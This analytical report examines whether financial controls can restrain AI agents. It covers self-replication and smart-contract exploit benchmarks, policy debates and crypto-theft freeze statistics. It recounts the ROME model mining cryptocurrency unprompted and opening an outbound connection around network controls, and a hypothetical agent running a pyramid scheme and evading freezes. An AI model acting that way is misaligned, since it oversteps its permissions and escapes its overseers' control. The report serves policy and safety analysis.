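The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, created RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. In some tests, the agent must pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

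The 11 tests also cover stealing a model's weights, copying the model to new machines and keeping it running there, so the 60 percent is not a pass rate for identity checks. The top models did best at the early stages, which include obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. A real agent would have to get through every stage. If it had a 60 percent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴), although it could try again after a failure.

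The institute thought these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because its tests are simplified and a real agent would also have to avoid detection. It keeps the details of its riskier tests secret, so outsiders cannot judge how closely its identity checks resemble a bank's. An agent that opened an account could also still be caught later, as the Indian exchange caught customers by watching what they did after opening theirs. However, the models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

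### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

Smart contracts are an obvious target for an agent because their code is often public and they pay out without a human's approval. They routinely hold more than $100 billion in total, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025.

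For each contract, the researchers copied the state of the blockchain onto an isolated computer. The agent had an hour to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it. It passed if its balance of the blockchain's own token, ether or BNB, grew by at least 0.1. Because the models might have read about some of these attacks during training, the researchers also reported results for attacks that happened after the models' training data ended.

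*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 newer attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking ability, performed best.

| Test | Contracts or attacks | Exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, ten models together | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
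| Attacks after training, three models together | About 34 | 19 | Up to $4.6 million |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw, two models | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |
| May 2026 update, Mythos Preview alone | 12 | 12 | $35 million |

The dollar totals depend heavily on a few contracts that held large sums. Two flaws account for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model in the 2025 test, took $3.7 million, $3.5 million of it from one flaw. GPT-5 found the same flaw but took only $1.12 million from it, because it attacked fewer of the places where the flaw could be exploited.

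Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated takings have doubled every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. This doubling rate is a poor measure of how fast skill is growing, since exploiting one more contract that holds a lot of money can double the total. Xiao and colleagues found that takings depended mainly on how much money a contract held and had no meaningful link to the attack's complexity. Mythos Preview also exploited all 12 contracts in the update, so later models have little room to improve on that set.

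Of these tests, the search for unknown flaws most resembles how an agent might make money. GPT-5 examined all 2,849 contracts for $3,476, or $1.22 each, and would have made a profit of $218. At the dollar an hour used in earlier examples, that profit would keep one copy of an agent running for nine days. Better timing could have increased the profit, because one of the flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it but nearly $19,000 a few months earlier. Costs are also falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model typically had to process for a successful attack fell by about 70 percent.

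An agent would also face competition for this money. Four days after the test found one of the two flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous hacker took the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners.

EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, also shows rapid improvement. In its tests of draining funds, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) object that EVMbench covered only 14 combinations of model and software, and that the vulnerabilities it tested came from public auditing contests. OpenAI cautions that widely used contracts receive more scrutiny than those in the test and may be harder to attack.

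Neither benchmark includes a cash-out step. The simulation ends once the agent has the tokens, before a victim could publish the agent's address, an issuer could freeze its balance or an exchange could ask for its documents. SCONE-bench also gives the agent a million ether or BNB to start with, so it doesn't have to raise money for an attack. The Munchables thieves succeeded in taking ether but converted almost none of it. The 35 million dollars is therefore an estimate of what an agent could take, and a real agent might be able to spend very little of it.

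### ROME's unrequested mining

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an experimental model, to carry out long programming tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for newly created coins.

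The researchers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured server, but the alerts kept recurring at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the researchers compared the times of the alerts with their records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that ROME had started these actions itself. It had not been asked to take them, and they were not required for any task.

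In one case ROME opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the company's controls on incoming traffic. ROME also used the processors it was training on to mine cryptocurrency. The ROME paper presents these as separate findings, but *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes the connection as a means of mining.

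The researchers regarded ROME's mining as a side effect of letting a model use tools during reinforcement learning. Currency News' *When agentic AI goes rogue with crypto* (2026), an opinion column, suggests instead that ROME had concluded that more computing power meant better results and had tried to get more. The researchers did not report any such reasoning, and mining took processors away from ROME's own training. Their account of the incident doesn't include how much ROME mined, which wallet received the coins or whether anyone spent them.

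ROME is therefore good evidence that a model can start producing cryptocurrency unprompted, but weak evidence that it was seeking money or could have used it. The company that ran the machines detected the traffic by monitoring its own network, and financial controls played no part. Newly mined coins have no earlier owner, so there is no stolen balance for an issuer to freeze or an exchange to recognise.

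### Agents with wallets of their own

Developers have also openly given agents wallets. The best-known of these agents is Terminal of Truths, a chatbot with its own social-media account. Its wallet contained a joke token called GOAT, which it promoted until its holding was worth more than a million dollars. The chatbot reached the sum used in this report's running example without stealing or running a profitable business, because people were willing to buy a token it talked about.

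Other agents have lost money. Marino and Juels describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone 100 dollars but sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. An attacker covertly gave another agent, AIxbt, a command that made it send 100,000 dollars in ether. An agent that had escaped with stolen money would be vulnerable to the same mistakes and tricks, and it could hardly report a theft to the police.

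There is less evidence of steady earnings. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. That would barely cover the 168 dollars it costs to run one copy for a week at a dollar an hour. They also note that most agents with wallets rely on a single source of income, usually a joke token, and could lose it if a platform changed its rules.

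Who owns an agent's wallet affects how much control people keep. A developer could give each copy of an agent its own wallet, make all copies share one, or let each keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus to the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the last two arrangements to come first because they pay the developer. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the agents by withdrawing the money. If agents made regular payments to a developer, investigators would also have a person to look for.

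Agents are getting more financial tools too. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public finance-related servers that connect AI models to outside services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers let an agent make transactions, such as asset transfers or trades, instead of only reading data. The institute looked only at public listings and didn't check whether each tool worked as described or how much it was used.

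### What an agent can buy with tokens

An agent needs to convert its crypto to ordinary money only to buy things that its suppliers won't sell for crypto. Its most basic needs are access to a language model and a server, and some companies sell both for crypto. It may also need data, software or human help.

Machine-to-machine payments have the clearest usage figure of any category. Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare launched x402, a standard for these payments, in September 2025. When an agent requests a paid resource, the website replies with a price, the agent pays from its wallet, usually in a stablecoin, and the website delivers the resource. The agent doesn't need a login or human confirmation. Currency News reports that x402 had handled more than 100 million payments by the end of 2025. That figure doesn't measure the payments' value, and many were probably tiny, since agents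 use x402 to buy things like a single request for data.

Some online platforms let agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent could use such a platform to recruit people for crimes. An agent would also need people to get through checks that software can't pass alone. There are no reliable dollar totals for the labour or computing that agents buy with tokens, and FATF has likewise complained that data on direct purchases are limited.

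When an AI agent pays in tokens, the recipient has to convert them to bank money. A server company that accepts tokens must still pay for electricity, equipment and staff, mostly in bank money, so it has to sell at least some of the tokens. If an exchange traces those tokens to a theft, it may freeze the company's account. The company therefore has a reason to refuse stolen tokens even if no law requires it to identify its customers. That reason doesn't apply to an agent's trading profits, which have no link to a crime.

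Large cloud providers normally ask a new customer for a phone number and a payment card. This is a lighter check than a bank's, but the card can usually be traced to a person or company that a bank has identified. An agent with only crypto tokens would need a helper to open such an account, or a provider that accepts crypto. Qu and colleagues suggest that providers could also look for unusual patterns of automated purchasing, which would not depend on how the customer pays.

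The million dollars from the earlier example shows how much computing an agent could buy this way. Suppose the agent holds it in USDT and swaps it for ether to avoid a freeze, losing 12 percent as the Binance thieves did:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.12) = 880,000 dollars

At a dollar an hour per copy, $880,000 would run 100 copies of the model for a year, compared with 114 without the swap. At ten dollars an hour, it would run ten copies. A sale this small would probably lose much less than 12 percent.

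GPT-5 searched 2,849 contracts, which were all the contracts on one blockchain that met the researchers' conditions over six months. The same 880,000 dollars would pay for that search about 253 times, so the agent would run out of suitable contracts there long before it ran out of money.

### The argument that finance gives control over agents

Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, argued in September 2025 that financial access could be one of the best ways to control AI agents. His article, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, appeared on Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff give their own views. It begins with the existing approach of controlling the chips that companies need to train powerful models. Chips suit this purpose because only a few companies make them, and governments can count them, detect them and stop people from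 getting them.

Chip controls restrain a model less once it has been trained. What the model can do then depends partly on its tools, and money is an unusually powerful one. An agent with money can hire people for tasks it cannot do, buy computing power to copy itself, or pay for advertising to influence the public.

Denton argues that finance has much the same advantages as chips. Payments are measurable, and most of them pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which can see the payments and exclude customers. Governments already use these institutions to enforce identity checks and sanctions. The controls don't have to catch every payment, as long as they make unwanted activity difficult enough. Cutting off an agent's access to the financial system could serve as a "kill switch", and a regulator could restore access if the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

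Denton suggests requiring people to register wallets that agents control, limiting what those wallets can spend or buy, and sending unusual payments for review. An authority could also have standing power to cut off agents in an emergency. People would keep their present freedom over their own money, so agents would face stricter rules than humans.

Denton accepts that an agent could use crypto to avoid banks, but gives two reasons why this might not matter much. Most important economic activity, including hiring and procurement, still depends on regulated finance, so an agent would eventually have to use an exchange. Complex networks also tend to become concentrated, even when their designers want to avoid it, and exchanges and stablecoin issuers are likely to become the new control points.

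### The argument that tokens escape this control

Marino and Juels think that giving agents crypto creates dangers that ordinary money does not, because of four features of blockchains. No central company runs the network, so generally nobody can freeze an account. Transactions and most smart contracts are permanent. Addresses do not reveal who owns them. A smart contract can pay someone automatically once its conditions are met, so two parties can do business without trusting each other.

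In one hypothetical example, an owner tells an AI agent to increase its crypto holdings however it likes, and the agent creates a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Even if people discover the fraud, they may be unable to delete the contract, which can keep attracting victims after the agent has stopped running. The contract's address may not reveal which agent created it, so people may not know which one to switch off. The agent could then use the proceeds to fund a second contract that offers a reward for a crime. Because that contract would pay automatically, it would reassure criminals who might otherwise doubt that they would be paid.

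Marino and Juels want developers to treat access to crypto as itself a dangerous capability, because an agent that has it can easily acquire other resources. They recognise that off-ramps and stablecoin issuers can interfere, but argue that an agent could learn to avoid them, for instance by choosing exchanges with weak checks. They also accept as reasonable the objection that the possibility of such interference makes the dangers milder.

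### How the two arguments hold up

The thefts of 2026 support Denton's prediction about concentration. Two issuers, Tether and Circle, froze most of the money that was frozen after the Binance theft. The x402 standard may strengthen their position, because an agent that pays in stablecoins must keep some of its money in a form an issuer can freeze. Arbitrum's council took ether back from the KelpDAO thieves without their key, so Marino and Juels go too far when they write that no entity can undo a theft of crypto from a smart contract.

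Control over stablecoins doesn't extend to ether on Ethereum or to bitcoin, as the Bybit theft showed. Denton's argument is strongest for agents that repeatedly use a stablecoin or an exchange, and much weaker for one that can hold ether and find a supplier who accepts it.

A more serious problem for Denton's proposals is that a public blockchain shows a wallet's payments but not whether a human or a program controls its key. Registration and spending limits would therefore depend on developers declaring their agents' wallets. A careful company probably would, but an agent that had escaped its developer would have no reason to. Marino and Juels expect such an agent's ordinary trading not to stand out from everyone else's. Exchanges could apply the stricter rules to every unregistered wallet, but then people would lose the freedom that Denton wants to preserve.

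Smart contracts also depend on people more than the pyramid-scheme example suggests. Tornado Cash's contracts kept working after the US Treasury sanctioned them, but people used them far less once websites and wallet programs stopped supporting them. An agent's pyramid scheme could similarly be made harder for victims to reach. A contract can also pay automatically only if it can verify that its conditions have been met. It can verify a transfer of tokens by itself, but it needs an outside source of information to verify that someone has committed a crime or delivered a server.

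The ROME case shows a gap in Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. ROME did not need to buy computing power because it was already running on its developer's machines. An agent that stole computing power by breaking into other people's computers would not need to buy it either, so cutting off payments can restrain only agents that buy what they need.

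The two sides also judge success differently. Denton wants controls that make harmful activity harder, even if some of it continues. Marino and Juels are more concerned about an agent that evades the controls, whose actions might then be irreversible. Qu and colleagues concede that central control could make self-funding agents rarer but doubt that it could prevent them entirely. They add that rare agents could still do a lot of damage, as early computer viruses did. Denton's standard is too low if one escaped agent could cause a catastrophe, but if the main danger is large numbers of agents committing fraud, making most of them unprofitable would be an achievement.

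### Tying an agent to a verified owner

Several proposals would address the observability problem by linking each agent to a person or company. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that banks have less of this problem than crypto because someone has to open the account, pass the identity check and accept responsibility. On a blockchain, a program can begin trading as soon as it has an address. The proposed "Know Your Agent" checks would establish whom an agent acts for and what that person has authorised it to do.

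*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and sell, divides responsibility between whoever deploys the agent and the company that runs the underlying service. The deployer would pass an identity check and attach their legal identity to the agent's digital one. The company would watch for money laundering across all the agents on its platform. The agent would have no legal duties, since no country licenses AI agents as financial institutions. The survey warns that without such a rule, criminals could pass money through a chain of agents to hide who ultimately owns it.

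An identity check on the owner does not prove that a particular program belongs to them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore combines four kinds of evidence: a fingerprint of the agent's algorithm, a fingerprint of its behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and a record of who has accepted liability for it. This might help distinguish one agent from thousands of nearly identical copies. Google's payment scheme for agents instead requires a sealed record of the user's original instruction for each purchase. The US standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity with a concept paper, cited in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026).

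*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents create their own identities without a human sponsor. People would decide whether to trust an agent by looking at its past transactions. An agent could offer its reputation as security for a loan, because a default would damage its ability to do business.

The weakness of this idea is that an agent can abandon a damaged identity and make another. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) warns that reputation may fail to keep agents honest when such a reset is cheap. In simple terms, let G be what an agent gains by cheating, R the value of its reputation and K the cost of building an equally good one. Cheating pays when

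G > min(R, K)

If an agent's reputation is worth $10,000 but the agent can replace it for $500, the threat of losing it deters only frauds that would gain it less than $500. A verified owner makes a new identity more expensive, because the owner cannot easily become somebody else. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats would have a similar effect, even without a named owner.

Qu and colleagues consider a limited legal status for agents, under which an agent could be sued, fined, and required to carry insurance or post a bond. They worry that owners would use this status to avoid blame for harm their agents caused. They prefer to make the agent's funds available for freezing or seizure, while keeping the people who enabled or profited from it liable too. Whether the funds can be frozen or seized depends on where the agent keeps them, because a court order cannot by itself move ether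 out of a self-custody wallet.

Requiring an AI agent to have a verified owner would help an honest agent more than it would restrain a determined thief. If Tether froze an honest agent's tokens by mistake, the owner could appeal on its behalf. A dishonest agent could pay someone to lend their name, as North Korea's programmers did. The requirement would probably make such people more expensive to hire, but it would not guarantee that they controlled the agent.

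Some of the safeguards Marino and Juels propose avoid this problem by limiting the wallet itself. A developer could cap what an agent spends, or use a wallet that requires a human to co-sign each payment. An agent can easily create another wallet without those limits, but it would still need the human's signature to move its existing money there. The safeguard doesn't cover money that the agent later earns or steals and receives directly in the new wallet.

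## How often the controls worked: the cases and the totals compared

In the large thefts of 2025 and 2026, exchanges, token issuers and network operators stopped between 0 percent (Drift) and 45 percent (Binance) of the money. Thefts of that size are rare, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Several companies publish totals that cover hundreds of thefts. Most of these totals show a much lower success rate than the Binance case, but they depend heavily on what each company counts.

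### The totals for 2025 and early 2026

The most detailed count, Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026), covers 255 thefts in 2025. Thieves took $4.04 billion in all, about twice as much as in 2024. Global Ledger's analysts followed the money only until it reached a mixer or a company such as an exchange, because tracing beyond that point often produces errors. They therefore did not measure how much the thieves eventually turned into cash.

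By the time of the study, $385 million (9.5 percent) was frozen and victims had got back $263 million (6.5 percent). Another $1.97 billion (48.8 percent) was "unspent", meaning the thieves had never moved it or had stopped moving it.

The frozen total is too high because it includes $83.9 million that attackers took from Nobitex, an Iranian exchange, and deliberately sent to addresses nobody can use. Global Ledger explains this in a footnote but still counts the money as frozen, although no control stopped it. Without Nobitex, the frozen share falls to 7.6 percent. More than half of the remaining frozen money came from a single theft, at the trading platform Cetus.

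Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026), another version of the same study, splits the results by half-year. The table adds figures for early 2026 from Sypalo and Syrotin, who also work for Global Ledger. The percentages for the two halves of 2025 are approximate because they come from rounded totals.

| Period | Thefts | Stolen | Frozen | Returned | Thefts with any recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
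| First half of 2025 | 119 | About $3.0 billion | $379 million (13%) | $139 million (4.6%) | 5 (4.2%) |
| Second half of 2025 | 136 | About $1.04 billion | $5.8 million (0.6%) | $124 million (12%) | – |
| First half of 2026 | 224 | $1.32 billion | – | About $143 million (10.9%) | 16 (7.1%) |

The freezing rate fell to about half a percent in the second half of 2025, which had no cases like the three thefts with the most frozen money. Those had all happened in the first half. The lower rate is probably closer to what an ordinary thief faced than the 9.5 percent for the whole year.

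The returned share more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and Sypalo and Syrotin conclude that recovery has improved. However, the share was already about 12 percent in the second half of 2025, so it has since fallen slightly. They also list Arbitrum's freeze of $71 million from the KelpDAO theft among the successful interventions. If they counted that money as returned, it makes up half of the returned total for 2026, although Arbitrum's governance had not yet decided what to do with it. Without it, the returned share would be about 5.5 percent.

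The share of thefts with any recovery also rose, from 5 of 119 to 16 of 224. One large case cannot distort that count, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. In three of the 16 cases, at Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance, the attackers accepted bounties of about 10 percent and returned the rest. Elsewhere, the project Loopscale recovered all its money after promising not to take legal action if the attacker met a deadline.

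### Frozen, returned, unspent and cashed out

Three weeks after the Binance theft, about $2.8 billion was frozen but only $32 million was back with Binance, according to 채 (2026), in *바이낸스 해킹 연계 지갑, 나흘간 이더 약 48만 개 이동…일부는 비트코인으로 교환*. Binance had recovered only 0.5 percent of the stolen money, but part of the remaining 99.5 percent was frozen, so the thieves could not use that part either.

Seizure is a step between freezing money and returning it. On the day the FBI announced that it had seized more than $1.2 billion, Binance said it had replaced everything the thieves took, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. Customers therefore had their money back, but Binance had covered the loss and the thieves still had the tokens that had not been frozen. After the Drift theft, Tether likewise put up $127.5 million to help repay users, although Circle had frozen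 nothing.

In 2025, theft victims did not recover $3.78 billion, or 93.5 percent of what they lost, but more than half of that money was still unspent. Subtracting the unspent and returned money from total losses leaves at most $1.81 billion, or 45 percent, that thieves could have cashed out. If the unspent figure does not already include the frozen money, the maximum falls to $1.42 billion, or 35 percent. Even this lower figure includes coins in mixers that their owners may not have sold yet.

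The categories in Global Ledger's study probably overlap in other ways too. For Bybit, it lists $72.5 million frozen and $38.4 million returned, or $111 million together, but Bybit's own total in August 2026 was only $79 million. The simplest explanation is that exchanges froze much of the money before returning it, so adding the two figures counts it twice. Across all 255 thefts, the share frozen or returned was therefore between 9.5 and 16 percent.

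Amounts that thieves "moved" are even less reliable as a measure of cashing out. Faisal (2026), in *Binance Hacker Moves $594 Million in Stolen Ether in Two Days*, explains that only part of the $594 million went through swapping services, while the thieves spread the rest over new wallets of their own. Global Ledger's totals for 2025 count some money more than once, because the same dollar can pass through several services. They include $2.01 billion sent through bridges, $902 million through automated trading and lending services, $650 million through mixers and similar tools, and $530 million to exchanges. Together these exceed the amount stolen, even though nearly half of the stolen money was unspent.

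The $530 million sent to exchanges, 13 percent of the total, is the closest available figure for the amount cashed out. It may include deposits that exchanges froze, and it may leave out money that thieves cashed out through private brokers.

### Why other estimates differ

Binance's research department estimates that authorities and exchanges recovered or froze about 11 percent of illicit crypto funds in 2025, according to BitcoinWorld's *Crypto Crime Fighters Recover 11% of Illicit Funds in 2025*. This falls within Global Ledger's range of 9.5 to 16 percent, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because Binance's estimate covers scams and ransomware as well as thefts and counts frozen, seized and returned money alike.

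BitcoinWorld misleadingly compares the 11 percent with a recovery rate of 0.2 percent in traditional finance and calls crypto 55 times more efficient. The crypto rate is a share of funds that investigators had already identified as illicit, while estimates for traditional finance generally try to include undetected crime, which makes the total much larger and the rate much lower. Including undetected crypto crime would lower the 11 percent too.

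Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Global Ledger, TRM Labs, Elliptic and Chainalysis all sell tracing tools. Global Ledger repeatedly invites readers of its study to book a demonstration, and says it labels risky wallets within an hour while the rest of the industry takes one to two weeks. Evidence that thieves move fast makes these tools look necessary, and evidence of successful freezes makes them look effective, so it is hard to say which way the figures might be biased. Binance has a simpler interest in showing that crypto is a bad place to hide stolen money.

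Journalists provide a partial check, since they have no tracing tools to sell. ICIJ found that Binance kept profiting from hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect transactions after it pleaded guilty. This shows that a company can report a high recovery rate while a lot of illicit money still passes through its accounts, though it doesn't disprove the 11 percent figure.

### How much one theft changes the average

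Adding the Binance theft to the 255 thefts of 2025 would raise the share of money frozen from 9.5 to 31 percent, but the other 255 victims would be no better off. A rate calculated by value helps estimate how much money thieves lose overall, but estimating the chance of a freeze in a typical theft requires a count of cases.

North Korea's share also depends on a few very large thefts. Sypalo and Syrotin attributed four of the 224 thefts in the first half of 2026 to North Korea, and those four accounted for 45 percent of the money stolen. The average North Korean theft took $150 million, compared with $3.29 million for the others. If US authorities are right to attribute the Binance theft to North Korea, adding it to the first-half total would raise North Korea's share to about 91 percent, from five thefts. That figure excludes the other thefts in the second half of the year, such as the Bitget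 theft.

Global Ledger attributes 47 percent of its 2025 total, or $1.89 billion, to North Korea, although its amounts for the two halves of the year add up to only about $1.7 billion. TRM Labs puts the share at 64 percent. Part of the gap may come from differences in what the totals include. Global Ledger counts $524 million from "rug pulls", in which a project's creators run off with investors' money. Leaving these out would raise North Korea's share of its total to 54 percent.

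The rise in North Korea's share of stolen crypto over several years is clearer than its share in any single year. TRM found that North Korea took less than 10 percent of all stolen crypto in 2020 and 2021, 22 percent in 2022 and nearly 40 percent in 2024. South Korea's spy agency estimated in December 2022 that North Korean hackers had taken about $1.1 billion in five years, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). TRM's total since 2017 had passed $6 billion by April 2026, and the Binance theft then roughly doubled it in one night.

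Industry averages by value therefore mostly describe thefts by a state with experienced hackers and brokers. Figures for the other thefts would be more relevant to a lone thief, or to an AI agent that took a few million dollars, but nobody publishes separate freezing rates for those thefts.

### How quickly thieves and victims act

In 68 percent of cases in the first half of 2025, thieves had started moving the money before anyone announced the theft. In 23 percent, they had already sent all of it to exchanges or mixers. In the second half of the year, the first figure rose to 85 percent and the second fell to 17 percent.

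Over the whole year, thieves first moved the money after 17 hours on average, and the public learned of the theft after about a day and a half. The first deposit at an exchange or mixer came after an average of 5.2 days and the last after 9.3 days. The thieves finished within a day in 28 percent of cases and within 29 days in half of all cases. They took more than a month in another 6 percent and had apparently not finished in the remaining 44 percent, so the 9.3-day average can only cover those who had.

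Victims have since become faster at announcing thefts. Sypalo and Syrotin found that the average time before an announcement fell from 37.2 hours in the first half of 2025 to 17.7 hours a year later. The time between the announcement and the first deposit grew from 50.8 to 75.5 hours. They suggest that publicity may have made thieves more cautious.

The total time from theft to the thieves' first deposit rose by only about five hours, from about 88 hours in early 2025 to about 93 in early 2026. In the second half of 2025, by Global Ledger's figures, thieves had waited longer still, about six and a half days. Exchanges now have an extra day to prepare for deposits of stolen money, but about four fifths of that gain since early 2025 came from earlier announcements.

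The response to the Binance theft was far quicker than average. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that, according to TRM's Ari Redbord, the two companies blocked that amount within roughly the first hour. This was 84 percent of everything Binance later counted as frozen, and weeks of further tracing added little.

Only 13 percent of the money stolen in 2025 went to exchanges, so Global Ledger is too optimistic in arguing that the industry could stop about 98 percent of cases by responding faster. Its estimate assumes that victims report thefts within ten minutes, tracing companies label the addresses in another ten, and exchanges block deposits within seconds. Even a perfect alert would not make it possible to freeze ether in a self-custody wallet, and the thief might respond by selling somewhere else.

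### How much money a thief can use

A thief can spend less than the amount that escapes a freeze. Let S be the sum taken, f the share that somebody freezes, and c the cost of converting the rest. Let q be the share of the unfrozen money that reaches a willing seller or off-ramp within a given period. The usable money is then

U = S(1 − f)(1 − c)q

A willing seller can be a company that accepts tokens for goods or services, so q does not have to involve a bank.

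None of the published studies measures c for a whole theft. The Binance thieves lost about 12 percent in one sale to get out of USDT, but almost nothing when they swapped ether for bitcoin through THORChain. The brokers' discount is unknown. The table uses 14 percent for c throughout, which is the highest share that helpers took in the North Korean job schemes.

| Theft and period | S | f | q | U |
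|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, first six months | $1.5 billion | 5% | 7–70% | $86–860 million |
| Binance, first 24 days | $6.34 billion | 45% | 0–33% | $0–980 million |
| Small theft, no freeze | $1 million | 0% | 0.01–100% | $86–860,000 |
| Small theft, complete freeze | $1 million | 100% | – | $0 |

For Bybit, the low value of q counts only the $100 million or so that a partner in Hong Kong is known to have helped convert. The high value counts everything that Elliptic considered laundered after six months, about a billion dollars:

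U = 1,500 × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.14) × 0.70 ≈ 860 million dollars

The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since laundered coins have not necessarily reached a buyer.

For Binance, nobody has documented any cashing out, so q could be close to zero. The upper limit is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that the thieves had sold everything no longer in wallets linked to them on 22 November, about $1.14 billion. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that the thieves had converted only about $175 million into bitcoin by 7 November and had not moved their main holdings. According to CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026), they did about 90 percent of their early mixing in four days, shortly before 20 November. If they mix coins before selling them, they had probably sold very little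 by then.

If the thieves eventually find buyers for everything they still hold, q rises to 100 percent. The Bybit thieves would end up with about 82 percent of what they took and the Binance thieves with 47 percent. The freeze permanently reduced what the Binance thieves could gain, whereas a shortage of buyers only delays the thieves' gains. A delay of several years may still matter to a government, or anyone else, that wants the money now.

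The delay has also cost the thieves money because ether's price fell. Faisal's figures imply a price of about $1,752 on 20 November, roughly a quarter less than on the night of the theft. The thieves had paid 325 million USDT for about 122,300 ether, which was worth $214 million by 20 November, a loss of 34 percent. About a third of the loss came from the bad exchange rate and the rest from the fall in price. The price could recover, but a thief who needs to sell that week would have to accept the loss.

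Small thefts have the widest range. A million dollars often sits at one address in one token, so a freeze tends to take all of it or none. The low value of q comes from the Munchables theft, in which the thieves converted $6,220 of $62.5 million before giving up after a day. At the same rate, someone who stole $1 million would have $86 to spend. A thief who already knew a broker could probably sell the whole amount and keep $860,000. Nearly all of the difference depends on whether the thief can find a buyer.

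The terms in the formula also affect each other. The threat of a freeze raised c for the Binance thieves, who accepted a bad price to get rid of USDT. Arbitrum's freeze seems to have raised q in the KelpDAO case, at least for a while, because the thieves hurried to launder what they still had.

Sanctions can lower q without freezing anything. Global Ledger found that exchanges received about $278,000 from Tornado Cash in the eleven weeks before the US Treasury removed it from the sanctions list (about $25,000 a week), and $66.7 million in the following 41 weeks (about $1.6 million a week). Law-abiding users probably sent some of this money, so these totals do not measure criminal cash-outs. But the increase suggests that the listing had kept many people from sending coins directly from the mixer to an exchange.

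### What the cases have in common

The table brings together the five largest thefts from the earlier sections, with the share that somebody could have blocked ("within reach").

| Theft | Stolen | Within reach | Stopped | What the thieves did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $6.34 billion | Over half | 45% | Waited, then sped up after nearly three weeks |
| Bybit | $1.5 billion | Very little | 5% | Converted most of it to bitcoin in eleven days |
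| Bitget | $387.5 million | About 19% | 0.08% | Moved most of it into bitcoin |
| KelpDAO | $292 million | About 25% | About 25% | Hurried after the freeze |
| Drift | $285 million | 81% | None known | Left the ether unmoved for weeks |

The controls stopped 34 percent of the money in these five thefts by value, or 6 percent excluding Binance. The simple average of the five percentages is 15 percent, and the median is 5 percent. All of these figures correctly describe how often the controls worked, so a single percentage is of little use without an explanation of how it was calculated.

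The type of token limited how much money could be frozen in each case, but money that could be frozen was not always frozen. The Drift thieves held a larger share of their money in tokens that could be frozen than the Binance thieves did, yet none of the Drift money was frozen.

The size of a theft has helped some thieves and hindered others. Huge thefts attract immediate attention and the proceeds are harder to sell, as the discount on the Binance money showed. Tether can also justify an emergency response to a billion-dollar theft more easily than to a theft of $50,000. The proceeds of the average theft by someone other than North Korea, at $3.29 million, are small enough to sell without much effect on prices and may be too small to prompt an emergency response.

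Thieves who did not need the money quickly, like the group behind the Drift theft, had an advantage, but exchanges can still freeze stolen tokens after a long wait. After thieves took $100 million from the blockchain company Harmony in June 2022, much of the money lay untouched for months. The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack* describes how Elliptic then traced it through Tornado Cash and alerted two exchanges, which froze $1.4 million, or 1.4 percent of the theft, when it arrived.

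Thieves had human helpers in most of the cases where they got money out. TRM reports that Chinese intermediaries, rather than the North Koreans, handled almost all of the KelpDAO laundering. Some of the money used to prepare that theft came from a bitcoin wallet controlled by Wu Huihui, the broker the United States had charged three years earlier. Before the Drift theft, the thieves sent representatives to meet the company's staff in person over several months.

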